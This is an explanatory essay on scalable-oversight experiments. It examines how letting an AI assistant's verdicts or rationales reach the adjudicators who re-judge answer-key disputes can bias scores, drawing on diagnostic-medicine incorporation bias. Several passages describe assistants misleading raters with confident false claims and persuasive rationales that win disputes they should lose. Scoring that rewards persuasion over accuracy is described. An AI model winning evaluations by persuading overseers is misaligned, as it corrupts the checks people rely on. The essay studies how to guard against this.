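# Incorporation bias when an AI assistant helps settle disputes over its own answers

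## How AI-assisted overseers are scored and how disputes with the answer key arise

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Developers use human ratings to check their models and to train them towards the outputs people rated well. This works only while raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) warn in *Human-AI Complementarity* that once raters cannot do this, training may reward outputs that merely look good.

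One proposed remedy is to give the rater an AI helper. Experiments are needed to show whether this works, because a helper that knows more than the rater can also mislead the rater. In these experiments, the *overseer* is the person who works with the AI and whose answers the researchers score. The *assistant* is the AI tool being tested, whose advice influences those answers. The *answer key* is the set of expert answers that the researchers first use to score the overseer, equivalent to the reference standard in medicine.

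Answer keys contain mistakes, so some of an overseer's apparent errors are errors in the key. Researchers who notice this ask someone to judge the contested answers again. If that second judge reads arguments that the assistant wrote, the assistant helps to form the standard used to test it. In diagnostic medicine, the resulting distortion is called *incorporation bias*.

### The sandwiching experiment

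If an AI system outperformed everyone, nobody could reliably mark its overseers' answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability is sandwiched between that of non-specialists, who do worse, and specialists, who do better. The non-specialists try to get good answers out of the model without specialists' help or writings, and specialists then judge the results. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model that has absorbed a great deal of both research and nonsense. Everyone may be in their position with later systems, but in this experiment specialists can still catch the mistakes.

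Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first trial. Participants could chat freely with a language model while answering multiple-choice questions. Some were exam questions from the benchmark MMLU, and others were about 5,000-word stories from the benchmark QuALITY, with five minutes for each. On MMLU the participants scored 57.2% alone, the model 65.6% at its best, and the participants with the model 75.4%. On QuALITY the figures were 48.6%, 66.9% and 76.8%. Only five people worked on each task, and the researchers dropped one from each group for doing so well unaided that the model could add little.

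Bowman and colleagues marked the answers against the benchmarks' own labels instead of asking experts to review them. This saved money, but it also removed the only person who could have noticed that a label was wrong. On MMLU, the participants' pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 questions, and 81% of those answers matched the label. The remaining sixteen or so were all scored as mistakes, including any where the answer was right and the label was wrong. Some presumably were real mistakes, since participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model made with confidence.

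The design is still in use. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a user who lacks the expertise to specify or check a piece of software works with a strong model on a requirements document, and the expert evaluator takes no part until the document is finished. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked non-experts to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific developments. The non-experts' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of an AI model, but did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer. The researchers wrote the statements, and therefore the answer key.

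In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 420 lay participants and scored their answers against the keys of existing benchmarks. On the questions where the assistant, GPT-5-mini, was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points where the assistant's own answer matched the key, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it didn't. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, which are so difficult that very few readers could check an answer in the key themselves.

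### One question, from answer to revised score

Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. The answer key was the labels in the public repository the X-rays came from. The repository labelled three of the knees healthy where the classifier predicted osteoarthritis, and a panel of radiology readers later agreed with the classifier's predictions.

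Suppose a student looks at one of these three and calls the knee healthy. The screen then shows the classifier's prediction, a confidence score and a heat map of the regions behind the prediction, and the student switches to osteoarthritis. The assistant's output first enters here, by design, because the experiment measures its effect on the overseer. Students changed their answer in about one in ten AI-assisted trials. By the repository's labels, 184 of these changes were from wrong to right and 59 from right to wrong.

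How much an assistant influences people's judgments depends on what it shows them. Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had crowd workers check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, and counted a rating as correct if it matched the majority view of three trained raters. Workers who saw only the search results and quotations the assistant had gathered did better than unaided workers where the assistant was right (79.3% against 71.3%), and no worse where it was wrong. Workers who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided workers where it was wrong.

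In the X-ray example, the student's final answer is osteoarthritis and the key lists a healthy knee. A *dispute* is a question on which the overseer's answer differs from the key. The assistant's advice also helps determine which questions become disputes. If the classifier had called the knee healthy and the student had accepted that answer, it would have matched the faulty label and nobody would have looked at the question again.

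The dispute now goes to an *adjudicator*, the person who re-judges it and decides whether the key stands. A ruling for the overseer and against the key is an *overturn*. The researchers choose what goes into the adjudicator's file, and the assistant's output can get there by several routes:

- The overseer's answer may simply be the assistant's answer, passed on.
- The overseer's written reasons may repeat arguments the assistant supplied.
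- The researchers may enclose the assistant's *rationale*, that is, its written argument or analysis in support of an answer.
- An adjudicator who looks things up with a chatbot may end up consulting the assistant itself, or a model very like it.

Baltay and colleagues closed all of these routes by having three readers (a radiologist and two residents) grade every image, disputed or not, without seeing the repository's labels, the classifier's predictions or the students' answers.

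Finally the researchers recompute the score, counting each overturned dispute as a correct answer. The result depends on two rates. The *correct-overturn rate*, a, is the share of disputes in which the overseer is right that adjudicators overturn. The *false-overturn rate*, b, is the share of disputes in which the key is right that adjudicators nevertheless overturn. Let S be the share of answers that match the key, and p the share of disputes in which the overseer is right, with the key right in the rest. Then:

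revised score = S + (1 − S) × [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

In an invented example, an overseer answers 100 questions and matches the key on 80, all correctly. Of the 20 disputes, the overseer is right in 5 and the key is right in the other 15, so the overseer's true score is 85.

| Adjudication | a | b | Correct overturns | False overturns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the key stands | – | – | 0 | 0 | 80 |
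| Adjudicator judges without the rationale | 80% | 20% | 4 | 3 | 87 |
| Adjudicator reads a persuasive rationale | 100% | 40% | 5 | 6 | 91 |

In the last row, the adjudicator catches every error in the key, yet the score ends up further from the truth than if nobody had re-judged anything. A rationale could equally raise a, the rate of correct overturns, and lower b, the rate of false ones, which would improve the score. Researchers cannot measure these rates from real disputes because they do not know which side was right. They can estimate them with *planted disputes*, which have a known right answer and are mixed in with the real ones.

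### Errors in the key and errors in the adjudication

A researcher worried about false overturns might leave the key alone, but that also biases the scores. Overseers then lose a mark for correctly rejecting a wrong answer in the key, and gain one for accepting a mistake by the assistant that also appears in the key.

Baltay and colleagues found 101 trials in which students had agreed with the classifier on the three X-rays described above. Under the repository's labels, all 101 counted as over-reliance on a faulty assistant, but under the panel's grades they counted as sensible reliance on a correct one. On two other images, the classifier and the repository both labeled the knee healthy, but the panel found osteoarthritis. Students had agreed with the classifier in 51 trials on those images, and using the panel's grades changed these from sensible reliance to over-reliance.

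The choice of key also affected the main result. Against the repository's labels, AI assistance raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. Against the panel's grades, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% on the 27 images the panel could place clearly on one side or the other, and the difference was no longer statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the shrinkage came from leaving out the 23 images the panel found borderline, and the repository's own labels give a similarly weak effect on the remaining 27, so the change doesn't show that bad labels had inflated the benefit. It is also unclear whether the panel was the better judge, since its members' agreement on the five-grade scale, before they met to discuss, was only 0.18 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Baltay and colleagues claim only that the conclusions changed with the key.

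A larger study, *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), shows how often adjudicators disagree on contested medical material. The researchers collected chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. Medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers served as annotators and marked factual errors section by section, and GPT-5 also searched for errors. The researchers then sent 834 sections to adjudicators, nearly all because the annotators had disagreed among themselves or with GPT-5. Some adjudicators were medical experts, who relied on what they already knew, and others were fact-checkers, who had to look for a source.

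Two medical experts each judged 114 of the sections and disagreed on 22 of them, or 19%. Pairs of fact-checkers disagreed on 66 of 203, or 33%. The experts' lower rate makes their judgments look more consistent than they were, because both found an error in 90 of their 92 agreements, and when verdicts lean so heavily one way, two people will often agree by chance. Corrected for chance, the experts' agreement was 0.05, close to zero. These sections were contested, so the rates don't indicate how reliable medical judgment is in general, but contested cases are the ones an adjudicator of disputes handles.

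The adjudicators also read comments in which the annotators and GPT-5 explained what they thought was wrong. The medical experts found an error in 65% of their judgments before reading the comments and in about 85% afterwards, reversing more than a third of the judgments in which they had first seen no error. Cecil and Freedman wanted the comments to influence the experts, since a comment can point to something an expert overlooked, but they acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could also sway the adjudicator. Most of the sections have no independent answer that would show whether a comment corrected an expert or misled them.

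GPT-5 had two roles in this study, because Cecil and Freedman also measured how well it detected errors, using labels that the adjudicating medical experts had helped to settle. Only GPT-5 had raised an alarm in 389 of the 834 sections. Against these labels, the run that had supplied the alarms and comments found 71% of the errors, and 90% of its alarms were correct. Nine new runs of the same model with the same instructions found a median of 67% of the errors, and a median of 82% of their alarms were correct. The gap roughly indicates how much a tool's scores rise when it helps shape the labels used to score it. It may overstate the gain in alarm accuracy, since some of the new runs' alarms that were counted as false could be real errors that no adjudicator examined.

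Anyone who runs such an experiment therefore has to decide what the adjudicator may see and which answers to re-judge. Some researchers would withhold the AI's output from the adjudicator so that the assistant's arguments cannot improve its score. Others would show the adjudicator those arguments, reasoning that an adjudicator who never reads them will miss errors in the key that the assistant has correctly identified. Still others object to re-judging only the disputed answers and then recomputing the score, a practice known in medicine as *discrepant analysis*. It leaves answers unchecked when the overseer and the key agree, even if both are wrong.

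## The case for keeping the AI out of the adjudication

Those who favor keeping the AI out of adjudication argue that the right answer should be determined independently of the tool being tested. Their reasoning comes mainly from diagnostic medicine, where researchers have written about incorporation bias since at least 1978.

### Incorporation bias in diagnostic medicine

Researchers measure a medical test's accuracy by giving it to a group of patients and comparing the results with a reference standard, the best available method of finding out who has the disease. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whose test is positive, and *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whose test is negative. Incorporation bias arises when a positive result on the test helps decide whether a patient counts as ill, which makes the study invalid, according to Kohn, Carpenter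 and Newman (2013) in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*.

*Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests* (Worster and Carpenter, 2008) takes its example from a study of children with shunts, which are tubes that drain excess fluid from the brain. Mater and colleagues measured how well X-rays of the shunt and CT scans of the head reveal a malfunction. They counted a shunt as malfunctioning if the neurosurgeon decided to operate on it. But the neurosurgeons undoubtedly looked at the X-rays and scans before deciding. A scan that suggested a blockage made an operation more likely, and the operation then counted as proof that the scan had been right.

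Kohn and colleagues give a more obvious example. One study reported how well a test for troponin T, a protein that leaks into the blood when heart muscle is damaged, predicts major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised troponin T. The figures for troponin T were therefore circular, although the researchers were mainly interested in a different marker. Some studies of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer had the same flaw, according to the Catalog of Bias, an online reference work, because they used the PSA result as one of the criteria for deciding who had cancer.

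Incorporation bias usually inflates both the measured sensitivity and specificity of a test. If a test wrongly flags a healthy patient and the result persuades the doctors that the patient is ill, the false alarm counts as a correct detection. If the test misses a sick patient and the result reassures the doctors, the miss counts as a correct all-clear. The Catalog of Bias notes that the figures can also come out too low, but most writers on the subject warn about overestimation.

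### Review bias and imperfect standards

A test can influence an assessor even when no formal rule requires its use. Maisel and colleagues studied a blood test for heart failure and had two cardiologists settle each patient's diagnosis from the medical chart. The cardiologists didn't see the blood test result, but they did see the chest X-ray. The study reported that an enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. Kohn and colleagues think this shows only that the cardiologists gave heart size a lot of weight in their diagnoses.

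In *review bias*, the assessor knows the test result, but no rule makes it part of the reference standard. *Assessing risk of bias and applicability* (Reitsma, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022), a draft chapter of the Cochrane handbook on reviewing diagnostic studies, describes incorporation bias as the extreme form of review bias. Kohn and colleagues use "incorporation bias" for both. This wider usage suits AI experiments, because an adjudicator who reads the assistant's argument may give it no weight, full weight or anything in between.

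Knowing the result does more harm when the reference standard depends on judgment. A laboratory machine gives the same reading whatever its operator has heard about the patient, but an expert weighing unclear evidence may be swayed. Disputes over an answer key often require this kind of judgment, as the disagreement among Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudicators suggests.

A standard can also be wrong without any influence from the test. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, describe a study that compared chest CT scans for COVID-19 with a PCR test, which can miss early infections. A scan that correctly showed an infection the PCR test had missed counted as a false alarm. The study put the scans' specificity at 25%, and its authors acknowledged that this might be too low.

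An imperfect reference standard tends to make a test look worse than it is when their errors are unrelated, but can make it look better when both tend to fail on the same patients. A faulty answer key is an imperfect standard, and re-judging disputed answers is meant to correct it. If the AI takes part, the worry is that the revised key will be biased towards the assistant, and researchers will be unable to tell how much of its higher score comes from corrected mistakes and how much from that bias.

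### What reporting and appraisal rules require

Medical researchers have written these concerns into checklists. Item 13b of STARD 2015, a reporting checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, requires authors to state whether the people assessing the reference standard had access to clinical information and to the results of the test under study. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar et al., 2016) explains that accuracy figures will be too high if the test result guided the final classification. It adds that the item only requires disclosure and is not a judgment on whether blinding is desirable.

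An extension for AI, STARD-AI, followed in 2025. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) complain that none of the five reporting guidelines they considered, including STARD 2015 and STARD-AI, requires authors to say whether the reference standard was established independently of the test. The complaint is a little too strong for STARD 2015, because item 13b covers access to the test's results. But item 13b doesn't cover their main concern, which is a reference standard that experts derive from the same image the AI analysed.

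In *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, Oettl, Zsidai and colleagues (2026) tell authors to report whether the people interpreting the reference standard were blinded to the AI's output, and call blinding crucial for preventing review bias.

Reviewers who appraise finished studies have long used a separate tool, QUADAS-2. One of its questions is whether the assessors interpreted the reference standard without knowing the result of the test. A "no" flags possible bias, but reviewers can still rate the risk as low if they give reasons. Some reviewers apply a stricter rule to AI. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026) set a rule in advance that failure to blind annotators to the model's output was enough to rate a study's reference standard as high risk.

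QUADAS-C, an extension for studies that compare two or more tests, includes a question on whether the reference standard avoided incorporating any of those tests. If it incorporated only one of two tests, the comparison favours that test. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (2026), test comparisons include those between readers working with and without an AI's help. An experiment that compares overseers with and without an assistant has the same structure. If the adjudicators read the assistant's output, they are likely to favour the assisted group, which will make assistance look more beneficial than it is.

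QUADAS-3 replaced QUADAS-2 in February 2026, and the University of Bristol now recommends it for reviews of test accuracy. Reviewers first describe an ideal trial, then rate the risk of bias for each accuracy estimate. Under QUADAS-2, they rated the study as a whole. A study that reports one score against the original key and another after adjudication could therefore receive a different rating for each. Researchers who test AI assistants outside medicine don't have to follow any of these rules.

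### The circularity argument

If an adjudicator always sides with the assistant and an overseer always passes on the assistant's answer, every dispute is between the assistant and the key, and the adjudicator always overturns the key. In the formula for the revised score, the correct-overturn rate, a, and the false-overturn rate, b, are then both 1, so the score is 100% whatever the values of S and p. An assistant that is right 30% of the time gets the same score as one that is right 95% of the time, so the score carries no information about the assistant.

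It also hides whether people can catch the assistant's errors, which is what an oversight experiment is supposed to reveal. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, and the key is correct throughout. One overseer corrects all 40 mistakes and matches the key on every question. Another accepts every answer, matches the key on 60 questions and wins all 40 disputes. Both finish with a score of 100.

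No real adjudicator is this compliant, but a milder version of the problem remains whenever the assistant's output wins some disputes that it should lose. Take an overseer who always accepts the assistant's answer, and again assume that the key is correct. If the assistant's true accuracy is A, then:

revised score = A + (1 − A) × b

With b at 50%, an assistant that is 60% accurate scores 80% and one that is 90% accurate scores 95%, so a real difference of 30 points shrinks to 15. In general, if b is the same for both assistants, the difference between them shrinks in proportion to b.

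If b differs between assistants, their ranking can reverse. Suppose one assistant is 80% accurate and wins 10% of the disputes it should lose, while another is 70% accurate but wins 50% of them. The first scores 82% and the second 85%. A developer who chose between them by score would pick the more persuasive assistant, and one who trained on the scores would reward persuasion.

Kohn and colleagues make a similar point about studies that use the treating doctor's final diagnosis as the standard. Doctors who have seen a heart ultrasound will use it in making the diagnosis, so the study measures how well the scan predicts their conclusions. That may be worth knowing, but it depends on the doctors as much as on the scan. Similarly, a score from adjudicators who have read the assistant's arguments partly measures how often the assistant convinces them.

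A rise in the assistant's score looks the same whether it comes from correct overturns or false ones. Keeping the AI out of the adjudication removes one reason for adjudicators' mistakes to favour the assistant, but it doesn't eliminate false overturns, because adjudicators also make mistakes unaided. This argument doesn't prove that adjudicators do worse when they see the assistant's output.

### Verdicts, arguments and shared evidence

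The assistant's verdict alone can influence an adjudicator. In *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026) tested how well four language models could pick out the relevant studies for a medical review from their titles and abstracts. They used 790 references and took the answer key from a published Cochrane review of stem cell treatment after heart attacks. They ran each model ten times on every reference, one reference at a time. Because they suspected errors in the key, they flagged a dispute whenever all ten runs of GPT-5 or all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted it.

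Two trained reviewers then made the final decision on each flagged reference. They saw the title and abstract, the eligibility criteria, the original human decision and the models' unanimous decisions. They changed five references from "include" to "exclude", and the researchers calculated all the models' scores against the corrected key.

Changing five labels out of 790 matters because sensitivity depends only on the references that belong in the review, and the change cut these from 98 to 93. A model that rejected all five could have reached a sensitivity of at most 94.9% against the original labels, but 100% against the corrected ones. The two smaller models in the study, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, could not trigger a review of the key. No one re-examined references on which the larger models agreed with a faulty label, and critics of discrepant analysis object to this same omission.

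Fagerberg and colleagues defend the correction. They attribute the five labels to the Cochrane team's habit of filing protocols, sub-studies and other related publications along with the trials, and they wanted to test the models against the precise eligibility criteria. This is plausible, and the reviewers saw both the human and the models' decisions. But the models were instructed to include protocols of eligible trials, and secondary analyses that met certain conditions, so the explanation doesn't by itself show that the five references should have been excluded.

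The researchers also take the five changes as a sign that the models can stick to the criteria. Circularity is hard to avoid here, because the evidence that the models were right is the verdict of reviewers who knew what the models had decided. This is less of a problem for the study's main question of how performance changes as a model receives more references at once, because the researchers scored every batch size against the same answer key.

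An adjudicator may also read the assistant's reasons. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts, for example, read GPT-5's comments. Even an adjudicator who sees neither the verdict nor the reasons may rely on the same evidence as the assistant.

An early example is SAFE, an automated fact-checker introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE uses a language model to split a long answer into individual facts, search Google for each one, and decide whether the results support it. On about 16,000 facts, SAFE agreed with crowdsourced human raters 72% of the time. The researchers rechecked a random 100 of the disagreements themselves, using Google Search, and judged SAFE correct in 76. This result supported their conclusion that such a tool can outperform human raters.

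Google Search was therefore the source of evidence for both the tool and the people judging it. If the top search results repeat a popular mistake, SAFE and the researchers are both likely to accept it, and a rater who knew better is marked wrong. This can happen even if the researchers never look at SAFE's verdicts. Searching the web is a sensible way to check a fact, and most of the 76 wins may well be deserved, but a check that uses the same source as the tool will tend to miss errors caused by that source.

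Alkhattab and Bokhary found this problem in 33 of 44 studies of AI systems that look for apical periodontitis, an inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root. In those 33 studies, the reference standard was an expert's reading of the same image that the AI had analysed. They found no study that described using the AI's output in the experts' labels, so this was not incorporation bias in the strict sense, and blinding the experts would not have helped. If a lesion doesn't show on the image, the expert and the AI will both miss it, and the study will count the AI's miss as a correct negative result.

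A lot of disease is missing from these images. In a study of human cadavers, a single digital X-ray view revealed only 27% of the cases that examination of the tissue confirmed. Alkhattab and Bokhary calculate what this would mean for an AI system that simply reproduces the expert's reading:

true sensitivity = (sensitivity against the expert × the expert's own sensitivity) + (1 − specificity against the expert) × (1 − the expert's own sensitivity)

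Suppose an AI has a reported sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, measured against an expert who detects 27% of disease. The AI flags 90% of the diseased teeth that the expert spots. If it flags those the expert misses only at its false-alarm rate of 2%, its true sensitivity is about 26%. This is a scenario, not a correction to any published figure, because a real system might find some lesions that experts miss, or might share their blind spots even more closely.

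One commercial AI product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when measured against two readers of the same X-rays, but 47.9% in another study, where specialists had judged the teeth from three-dimensional scans without seeing the AI's results. The two studies also differed in their patients, size and design, so the choice of standard may explain only part of the gap.

Keeping the assistant's words away from adjudicators makes them only partly independent of it, because the language model has probably learned from many of the textbooks and web pages they would consult. The assistant and the adjudicators may therefore repeat the same errors. Only evidence that the assistant didn't use, such as a new measurement, can expose these errors.

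### When no independent standard exists

Some conditions have no reference standard independent of the test. Worster and Carpenter say this of the shunt study, which would have been ruled out if complete independence were required. Because there was no other generally accepted way to define a malfunction, they thought relying on the neurosurgeon's decision was probably reasonable, and Pavlou and colleagues agree.

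Supporters of independence can accept this and still expect researchers to interpret the results carefully. Mater and colleagues concluded that X-rays and scans were relatively poor at detecting shunt malfunction. That conclusion stood because incorporation bias had probably made the tests look better than they were. Worster and Carpenter are concerned only about studies in which a test looks excellent. By the same logic, if overseers still score badly after an adjudication that favoured their assistant, the assistant probably didn't help them much, but a high score after the same adjudication would be weak evidence that it did.

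Researchers can also narrow their claims. Alkhattab and Bokhary recommend that studies that use an expert's reading of the same image as the standard should report "concordance" with that reading, not detection of disease. A study whose adjudicators read the assistant's analysis could likewise report how often the adjudicators agreed with the overseer, without calling this accuracy.

The shunt study is an unusual precedent because a neurosurgeon could hardly decide whether to operate without looking at the scans. Experts, by contrast, usually write an answer key without help from the assistant under test, so they are evidently able to judge those questions on their own. Reitsma and colleagues note that even when a diagnosis requires a panel to weigh many kinds of evidence, researchers may withhold the result of the test under study and give the panel everything else.

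The reply is stronger when the assistant knows more than the experts. Reitsma and colleagues warn that comparing a test with a reference standard is unhelpful if the test is expected to outperform it. Scalable oversight is meant for AI systems that know more than experts, and with these systems even a fully independent adjudicator may still uphold a mistake in the answer key.

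## The case for letting adjudicators read the AI's arguments

An adjudicator who works independently of the assistant can repeat the mistake that put the wrong answer in the key, because the adjudicator has probably had much the same training as the expert who wrote the key. If the assistant has explained the mistake, showing the adjudicator that explanation could prevent the error. People who favor sharing the assistant's arguments with adjudicators therefore treat those arguments as evidence.

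Supporters can also point out that withholding the assistant's argument isn't neutral. Many answer keys come with an explanation by the person who wrote the answer. An adjudicator who reads that explanation but not the assistant's argument has heard only one side. An adjudicator who reads neither has to solve the problem from scratch, which may take more time or knowledge than they have.

The comparison with medical tests is also imperfect. A blood test result contains no reasoning for a doctor to check, whereas a reader can check each step of an argument. The medical rule against showing assessors the test result therefore applies more naturally to the assistant's verdict than to its reasons.

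### Why checking an error can be easier than finding it

This position rests on the premise that people can often confirm an error they would not have found unaided. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bug in computer code, which is easier to verify than to find. It also uses a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. One of the paper's puzzles has nine variables, which allow 512 combinations. A wrong answer makes g true and both f and a false, and the critique cites a clause this breaks, "not g, or f, or a". A reader can confirm the critique by looking up just three values.

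The puzzle illustrates the premise but doesn't test it, because Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles in which critiques are easier to evaluate than answers. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the premise with 32 university graduates. In their first experiment, people wrote all the material. On maths questions from the Chinese university entrance exam, participants averaged 66% when they answered unaided, 83% when they compared two other people's answers, and 91% when they also read two critiques of those answers. Each question took about 15 minutes in all three conditions. Pooling several people's work explains part of the gain, but a majority vote among five unaided answers reached only 82%.

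The second experiment used AI-written answers and critiques on harder questions. In maths, participants scored 44% alone, and the larger of the two AI models scored 63%. Participants who compared two of that model's answers scored 69%, and those who also read its critiques scored 70%, so nearly all the gain came from the answers. On an English reading test, participants scored 34% alone and 67% after seeing the same model's answers. They would have done about as well by copying the model, which scored 66%. Participants in both experiments had two answers or two critiques to compare, whereas an adjudicator may read a rationale from only one side.

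### An objection that a reader can check

A physics question in the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam shows the premise at its best. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, include it among their examples of faulty answer keys. One observer sees four stars, with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, in a different frame of reference, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle, and star 3 at 135° to both. The question asks for this ratio, using the angles that the second observer sees:

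(1 − cos θ₁₄) / (1 − cos θ₃₄)

The key gives −√2, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2. The reviewer sided with the model, noting that the key's author had the correct expression but made a mistake in the final arithmetic.

Anyone who knows that a cosine is never greater than 1 can reject the key. Neither 1 − cos θ₁₄ nor 1 − cos θ₃₄ can be negative, so their ratio cannot be negative either. An adjudicator can check this without knowing any relativity or trusting whoever raised the objection.

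Confirming the model's answer takes a little more work. Write d₁₄ for 1 − cos θ₁₄, and likewise for the other pairs. Observers in relative motion see different angles between the stars, but special relativity guarantees that they agree on the value of (d₁₄ × d₂₃) / (d₁₂ × d₃₄). For the first observer all the angles are equal, so this value is 1. It must also be 1 for the second observer, which gives:

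d₁₄ / d₃₄ = d₁₂ / d₂₃ = (1 − cos 90°) / (1 − cos 135°) = 1 / (1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2

A reader who doubts the last step can multiply 2 − √2 by 1 + √2/2 and get 1.

The first check proves only that the key is wrong, and it would prove this even if the model had answered 5. An adjudicator who rules for the overseer after that check alone could replace one wrong answer with another.

Other objections are much harder to check. Another question in Humanity's Last Exam concerns the spectral action, a quantity in theoretical physics. In three out of four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol took an extra minus sign from a published paper that calculates a related but different quantity. Ansari and colleagues say the paper is correct, but its sign doesn't carry over to this question. If a rationale cited that paper, an adjudicator who looked it up would find the minus sign and might well be reassured. Only someone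 who knew the subject well enough to see that the two quantities differ would spot the mistake, and experts could disagree about whether the difference matters.

Some disputes depend on what the question means. A question in UGPhysics, a set of undergraduate problems, asks whether a particle on a spring can ever return to its equilibrium position more quickly when the resistance is below a certain level. The key's answer is no and the model's is yes. The model is right if "return" means reaching the position, since a particle with less resistance can get there sooner and overshoot. The reviewer faulted the key for this reason, but suspected that the question's author had meant "without overshoot". A good argument can help an adjudicator notice the ambiguity, but it can't establish what the author meant.

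### Experiments with AI-written critiques

Researchers at OpenAI have studied since 2022 whether AI-written critiques help people find errors. Saunders and colleagues asked paid labelers to list the flaws in summaries of stories and articles. Some labelers worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from an AI model, which they could use, edit or ignore. Labelers found flaws in 54% of the AI-written summaries when working alone and in 78% when they saw the critiques.

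Finding more faults helps only if the faults are real. To check this, the researchers had people write summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labelers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the AI's critiques and 27% without them. The people who had written the flawed summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted labelers to be valid, compared with 73% of those from unassisted labelers.

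The share of invalid critiques therefore hardly changed, but their number rose. Assisted labelers made 0.96 valid critiques per summary and unassisted labelers made 0.62. Given the shares above, this implies about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with the AI's help and 0.23 without it. The rise from 27% to 45% resembles an increase in the correct-overturn rate. This part of the experiment has no equivalent of the false-overturn rate, because every summary had a flaw to find.

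Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code, and CriticGPT caught many more of them than other contractors did, even though those contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. It also invented more bugs and raised more trivial complaints than people did. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone. They also invented more problems than those working alone, but fewer than CriticGPT.

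One part of the study resembles adjudication. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When the model reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

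The difference suggests that critiques reveal errors a second reader would miss, but the two groups of answers weren't comparable. The 24% comes only from answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and these probably contained more real errors. McAleese and colleagues don't report how many of the lower ratings were deserved. But the contractors weren't simply agreeing with whatever they read, since in the other 76% of cases they didn't report a problem that serious.

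A successor to CriticGPT now reviews code as part of OpenAI's everyday work. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that programmers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This isn't a measure of accuracy, because a programmer may ignore a correct comment or act on a mistaken one. Trębacz and colleagues chose to miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, and they give a rule for when a comment is worth making. The value of this expression should be as high as possible:

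(chance the comment is correct × cost it saves) − cost of checking it − (chance it is incorrect × cost of a false alarm)

The same reasoning applies to a rationale. In adjudication, the harm from a false alarm is a false overturn, and the effort needed to check depends on the subject. A programmer can often test a comment by running the code, but someone weighing two readings of a historical source has no such test.

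The rate of false alarms also varies widely between systems. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, puts the share of invented flaws at about 3.6% for Reviewer2 and 16.2% for CycleReviewer. None of the systems invented a critical flaw. That is encouraging for reviews of whole papers, where a minor complaint seldom changes the outcome, but less so for questions with short answers, where a single misplaced minus sign is enough to make the answer wrong.

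### Experts who accept an explanation

People who build question sets already let one party to a disagreement argue its case. GPQA is a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions, and others in the same field tried to answer them, as a way to estimate how many had a single correct answer. On the full set, the second group chose the writer's answer 65% of the time.

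After answering, the checkers read the writer's explanation and commented on the question. GPQA found from these comments that in about a quarter of the disagreements, the checker admitted to a mistake or described one. Counting those cases as agreement raised the agreement rate from 65% to 74%. GPQA used a similar rule to select GPQA Diamond, the subset that most developers use. A question qualified if both checkers answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

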